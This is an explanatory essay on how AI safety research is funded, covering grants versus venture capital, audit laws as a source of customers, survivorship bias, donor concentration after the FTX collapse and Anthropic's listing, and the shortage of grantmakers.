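Lean, a free language for writing proofs that a computer can check, began at Microsoft's research laboratory in 2013. In 2023 philanthropists, including the Simons and Sloan foundations, paid for a nonprofit to maintain it, mainly because they wanted to help mathematicians. Amazon has since used Lean to check the rules that control who can see what in its cloud services, and startups use it to train AI systems to write proofs. Lean has so many users because none of them has to pay for it, but it still needs donors for the same reason.

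The closest match to AI safety is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It aims to use AI to help build a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must never happen there. A second AI system may then control the grid only with a proof, or at least a measurable guarantee, that it will stay within the specification.

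An electricity company might buy such a guarantee, but only after somebody has shown that the method works on a real grid. ARIA is paying for a stage much like the one covered by the energy grants Howell studied, but at hundreds of times the cost of a $150,000 grant. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the grid, so if the model is wrong, the guarantee may not hold for the real grid. Checking the model may be the most expensive part.

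Commercial funding came in 2026, when &Truth and Pramaana Labs raised seed rounds. By then, Sequent already had Curve as a customer. All of these companies check things that people can specify, such as tax rules and payments. Nobody yet sells a proof that a general-purpose AI system will not harm people.

The time from first funding to first sale varied widely across the three kinds of research. Apollo took perhaps a year or two, and CompCert took about a decade. A ten-year venture fund could have waited for Apollo, but it would have been winding up when CompCert's first licences went on sale.

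### How law can create customers

A law can require companies to buy a service they would rather avoid. Publicly traded American companies must have independent accountants audit their accounts, so accountants don't need to persuade each company that an audit is worth the money. A similar rule for AI would give evaluators customers among developers that now prefer not to be tested.

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, and California's 2026 measures deal with auditors. Rules about who may be an auditor can matter as much as the requirement to hire one. If a state accepts almost anybody, developers will look for the cheapest and most lenient evaluator, as the factories in Gujarat did, but a requirement of ten years' experience may leave them with nobody to hire.

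A fixed date for compulsory audits also helps an evaluator raise money, because donors know when its need for grants should end. Suppose a small group spends $3 million a year and expects its first compulsory audits in two years. It needs $6 million to reach that point. Without a date, donors might have to fund it indefinitely.

But an audit law may create a market that is too small for venture capital. Suppose eight developers each have to buy two audits a year at $1.5 million per audit, for a total of $24 million a year. If a single evaluator won all of these contracts and investors valued it at five times its sales, it would be worth $120 million. The fund in the earlier example needed a company worth $1.8 billion, which is 15 times as much. A law like this could support several good evaluators, as nonprofits or modest businesses, and still not interest venture investors unless the evaluators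 found something else to sell.

Voluntary promises are a weaker source of income for auditors than legal duties, which would make renewals much more likely. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. Because the accord is not legally binding, a signatory may hire an auditor this year to show good faith and drop the auditor next year after a bad report. An investor should count that as one possible contract.

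Governments can also buy the work. The European AI Office needed METR's advice because it has to enforce the European Union's AI law, so the law has already created one customer, though not among the companies it regulates. American agencies that give small-business grants sometimes buy the technology they funded. Howell notes that this is common at the Department of Defense but that the Department of Energy does not do it. Coughter cites research which found that companies with these grants did nearly eight times as much federal contracting as companies with venture capital and produced three times as many patents, but had lower revenue and 15 per cent fewer employees. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what the grants caused. But it suggests that a technology company can survive for a long time on government customers without becoming the kind of business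 a venture fund wants.

Earlier grants may have mattered most by helping to develop tests that lawmakers could require. A legislature can't sensibly order companies to pass a test that nobody knows how to run. By the time politicians took an interest in AI audits, METR, Apollo and others had spent several years finding out what such tests could and couldn't detect. Investors funding this work in 2022 would have had to bet on laws that nobody had drafted.

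### Grants that left little behind

METR, Redwood, Apollo and Goodfire are easy to write about because they still exist. They have websites, staff who answer questions and reasons to publicise their success. A researcher who spent a $50,000 grant on an idea that didn't work may have left only a line in a funder's database. People who judge early grants by the groups they have heard of will therefore overestimate how well the grants worked, a mistake known as survivorship bias.

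Looking back at early grants can greatly overstate how often they succeed, because failed groups are harder to find. Suppose donors support 40 new groups, and after five years 8 are doing useful work and 32 have closed or moved on to other work. Someone who finds all 8 successes but only 2 of the failures would calculate a success rate of 80 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

A few failures are on record, mostly because the organisations survived them. In December 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told its supporters that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Few other groups were this candid. The failure may have been useful to others considering the same approach, but the institute had kept much of the research private, so they could learn very little about why it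 had failed.

Some grantees succeed at something other than what the grant was for. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, hoping to influence how it handled safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so by a venture investor's standards the grant would have been one of the best early investments in history. Whether it was a good grant depends instead on whether the influence made OpenAI more careful than it would otherwise have been, and whether the money helped speed up the race to build powerful AI. People in AI safety still disagree about both.

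Howell avoided survivorship bias because the Department of Energy had kept the names and rankings of the companies it turned down. She could follow the rejected companies as well as the winners, including companies that no longer existed. The list was confidential, so she had to become an unpaid employee of the department to use it.

Safety funders could do something similar by recording every applicant's score and letting an outside researcher find out five years later what became of those just above and just below the cut-off. Even a simple comparison would need around 240 winners and 240 near misses to detect an effect as large as the one on venture capital, a rise from 10 to 19 per cent. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, so it might have enough winners within two years, but many of its grantees never competed in an open call and so have no near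 misses.

Researchers studying early grants might learn more by asking whether anyone outside a funded group had used its work to make a decision, such as delaying a release or changing a safeguard, than by asking whether the group had survived. Survival is easier to check, but it would count a well-run group that nobody needs as a success and a finished project as a failure. Researchers would also have to ask rejected applicants, since some of them will have done the work anyway with other funding.

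## How dependence on a few donors limits the grant model

A rejected applicant can try elsewhere only if another funder has money, and most of the money for AI safety research comes from very few people.

### How much donors have given

Nobody knows exactly how much donors have given to AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, guesses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that the total for all years was under $5 billion by mid-2026. Trace, a public database, lists more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003, worth $2.8 billion in total. This total is also rough, because Manifund, which built Trace, guessed the amounts for funders that don't report their donations and mostly used AI to label each grant's subject.

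Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It committed $351 million to AI safety and security in 2025, about ten times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders gave out that year. Coefficient Giving's staff expected about $1 billion of its AI grants in 2026 to come from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. In its reply to MacAskill, Manifund treated $1 billion as roughly half of a year's philanthropic funding. If that is right, one couple supplies about half of the field's donations. The share is uncertain because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish every grant, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* was compiled without a figure for the unpublished ones.

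Most venture investment in AI isn't for safety, so a fairer comparison with grants counts only companies that sell safety tools. Goodfire, &Truth, Pramaana Labs and Sequent together raised about $249 million in 2026, roughly a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expected to grant from Good Ventures. That total leaves out other safety companies but includes a lot of money for checking ordinary software.

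### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By November FTX was bankrupt and the fund had closed. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the fund's grants at $132 million, including about $32 million for AI safety.

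Many grantees had to return donations made after 11 August, three months before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Suppose a group received $400,000 in September and had spent $150,000 of it on salaries by November. If it had to return the whole grant, it would need a new donor to cover the $150,000 it had already spent as well as next year's salaries.

Open Philanthropy rescued some of the groups that had taken money from FTX. In *New roles on my team* (2023), one of its grantmakers says she started the job in autumn 2022 and almost immediately began spending all her time on bailout grants, which continued until about late January. Open Philanthropy had few other people for its normal technical safety work. Its three previous grantmakers had left in 2021, and for a while Karnofsky had handled the larger grants himself. Groups that had never taken FTX money probably waited longer for grants as a result.

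Many of FTX's grantees belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where donations do the most good. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having several funders helps if they would stop giving for separate reasons. If each of four donors has an independent 10 per cent chance of stopping, a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all four. But if a single event with a 10 per cent chance would stop all four, the group is no safer than with one donor.

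### What Anthropic's listing has promised

Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 could produce thousands of new donors. So far, though, nearly all of the money is a promise:

| Source | Promise | Approximate value | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | $71 billion | Anthropic decides whom to pay and when |
| Seven co-founders | 80% of their equity | $112 billion | The founders keep pledges that are not legally binding |
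| Employees | Shares for causes they choose | $23 billion | They hand over the shares |
| Company match | Shares added to employees' gifts | $53 billion | Employees give first |

The first two values use the listing price of $83 a share. The other two are TechCrunch estimates, reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. They appear to use a later price of about $95, at which the fund's nearly 850 million shares would be worth about $81 billion.

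Such figures can change quickly. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the founders' pledge was worth $37.8 billion, based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic. By the time the company listed, the pledge's value had roughly tripled, only because the share price had risen.

The Public Benefit Fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic has suggested it might use the fund to give to nonprofits, pay particular groups directly or help workers whose jobs AI changes. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but has not said how much will go to safety research. Anthropic's board can add another 2 per cent of the company's shares each time its valuation rises by half.

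Anthropic has paid the city of San Francisco $50 million, money it says did not come from the fund. It has also committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on workers. Neither sum funds the kinds of research safety donors usually support.

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. About half of them take part in the company's donation-matching scheme, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company adds three shares for each one given by a longer-serving employee and one for each given by a newer employee. Some of these shares will go into donor-advised funds, accounts that let people take a tax deduction now and recommend grants later. A research group may therefore wait years for money that an employee has officially given away.

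Forecasts of new giving are even less certain. Spear's reports that Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at Stripe, projects that the AI boom will add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what Americans intend to give. Berger projects about $40 billion a year, but Stan notes that this assumes OpenAI lists its shares as well as Anthropic. Both projections cover every cause, including malaria and animal welfare. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI safety could receive around $5 billion a year if Ransohoff is right. That is about 14 per cent of her lower figure, which is possible, but no donor has promised it. A philanthropy adviser told Spear's before the listing that he had seen no hard evidence that billions were being committed to the world's big problems.

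### Donors whose wealth could fall together

If AI shares fell sharply, many of these donors would become poorer at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI developers were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent got an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's Claude but would have guessed higher. These are only one person's impression and a chatbot's guess, but a 10 per cent chance would matter to a group planning its budget.

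Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. Published figures suggest that Moskovitz is less exposed, at least to Anthropic. According to Forbes India, in late 2025 he had about $11 billion and Good Ventures had another $10 billion, while he and his wife held an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million, or 2.4 per cent of the total. The stake has probably become much more valuable since, and other technology shares could fall along with Anthropic's. Still, giving $1 billion a year would use only about 5 per cent of $21 billion, so the couple could keep giving through several bad years if they wanted to.

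The OpenAI Foundation is more exposed. Its quarter of OpenAI was worth about $213 billion in spring 2026, when the company was valued at $852 billion. If OpenAI and Anthropic each lost 80 per cent of their value, the foundation's stake would be worth about $43 billion and the Anthropic founders' pledge about $22 billion. Either sum would still be several times the total that donors have ever given to AI safety.

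A crash would do the most harm to groups that had grown because they expected more money. A nonprofit with $3 million in reserve that spends $3 million a year can survive for a year without donations. If it doubles its staff because it expects gifts from Anthropic employees, the same reserve will last six months.

Another of Chen's respondents suggested that this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had crashed. That makes sense if the crash happens because AI has stopped improving. But developers could also lose most of their value in a price war while their models became more capable and more widely used, or a government could shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's model, which is Chen's own example. In either case safety research would still be needed, and fewer people could pay for it.

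### Donors with an interest in the findings

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple and their foundation own no part of OpenAI, despite their 2017 grant to it.

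Since the transfer, any gains from Anthropic's success go to the couple's philanthropy rather than to them. A damaging report on Anthropic could still reduce the money they have for other causes, though probably not by enough to influence a funder of this size. Personal ties may matter more. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. None of this shows that Coefficient Giving has made a biased grant, but it is a reason for researchers who study Anthropic to have other funders too.

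The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger conflict of interest. If a $5 million grant led to a discovery that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose about $2.1 billion, more than 400 times the grant. It might welcome the discovery anyway, since a flaw found early could cost OpenAI less than an accident. It could also let someone else choose the projects, as OpenAI did when it funded the Alignment Project.

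Anthropic's fund would have the same difficulty if it paid for research on Anthropic's models, and so would employees who gave away some of their shares and kept the rest. METR refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers, so under its current rule it can't take any of their new wealth directly. The groups most careful about their independence may therefore gain the least from the listing.

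Donors' influence extends to the people who write about them. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article on Anthropic's donors. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that grants pay for most of its work.

### Whether money is what the field lacks

Grantmakers disagree about whether good projects lack funding. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applications when he first advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. He found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many applicants were growing beyond what the fund could support.

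Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, had a different experience. He agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical safety grants for a year or two. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. He and Mowshowitz may both be right, since Mowshowitz was judging many kinds of organisation and Favaloro only technical research.

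A shortage of grantmakers can also look like a shortage of projects. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* describes a grantmaker who took charge of interpretability and theory. He funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. The post suggests that other research areas of similar size are being neglected because nobody has been hired to look for projects in them.

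There may be only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world, according to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. If 50 of them had to distribute $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $20 million, or $100 million if the total rose to $5 billion. They could manage by making larger grants to organisations they already know, but those organisations can't always grow five times larger and still do good work.

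Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding people to start new projects. It has since invited founders to apply to Project Tailwind, which offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. The size of these offers suggests that the funder can't find enough good existing organisations to support.

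Hiring more grantmakers won't solve everything, because they need technical knowledge and some would otherwise do the research themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that Oliver Habryka, who created Lightcone Commons, also warns that applicants have reason to oversell their work and that many of the best grants are small. Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2 per cent of the money that goes through them, or $400,000 in a $20 million round. This could attract more evaluators, but a percentage fee also gives them a reason to favour bigger grants.

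A sudden increase in funding could do harm in some areas. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of organisations in Washington are ready to spend large sums on AI safety policy. If newly rich donors give them too much, opponents may organise against them and politicians may avoid the subject. He would rather donors built a wider range of groups first.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* recounts that four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. About three years after that first grant, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, its largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund was raising money for its regranting programme and chose one of the programme's best results as an example. Still, the example suggests that new donors in 2027 will find good uses for large sums only where somebody made small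 grants several years earlier. Money alone could expand existing groups quite soon, but creating more good groups also takes people who can find founders and judge their ideas.

### How investors compare

Companies with venture investors also depend on a few people, but the risks are different. If an investor goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell its shares in the company, and the company normally keeps the money the investor paid. Venture funds are also less likely to run out of money suddenly, because their limited partners sign contracts to supply it, while Anthropic's founders have signed no comparable contracts to donate.

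A venture-backed company is at risk when it needs its next round of funding, because investors may have lost interest in its field, as they did in renewable energy. A fall in AI share prices could drive investors away from a safety company, and if its main customers were AI developers, it could lose revenue at the same time.

A donor can respond to a crisis by giving more, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX collapsed, because a group can lose its other funders and still do useful work. A venture fund will rescue a company only if it still expects a good exit. But a company with steady customers may not need rescuing. If it spends $3 million a year and earns $1 million from bank customers, it can cut its costs by two-thirds and carry on, whereas a nonprofit funded only by grants has to find another donor or close.
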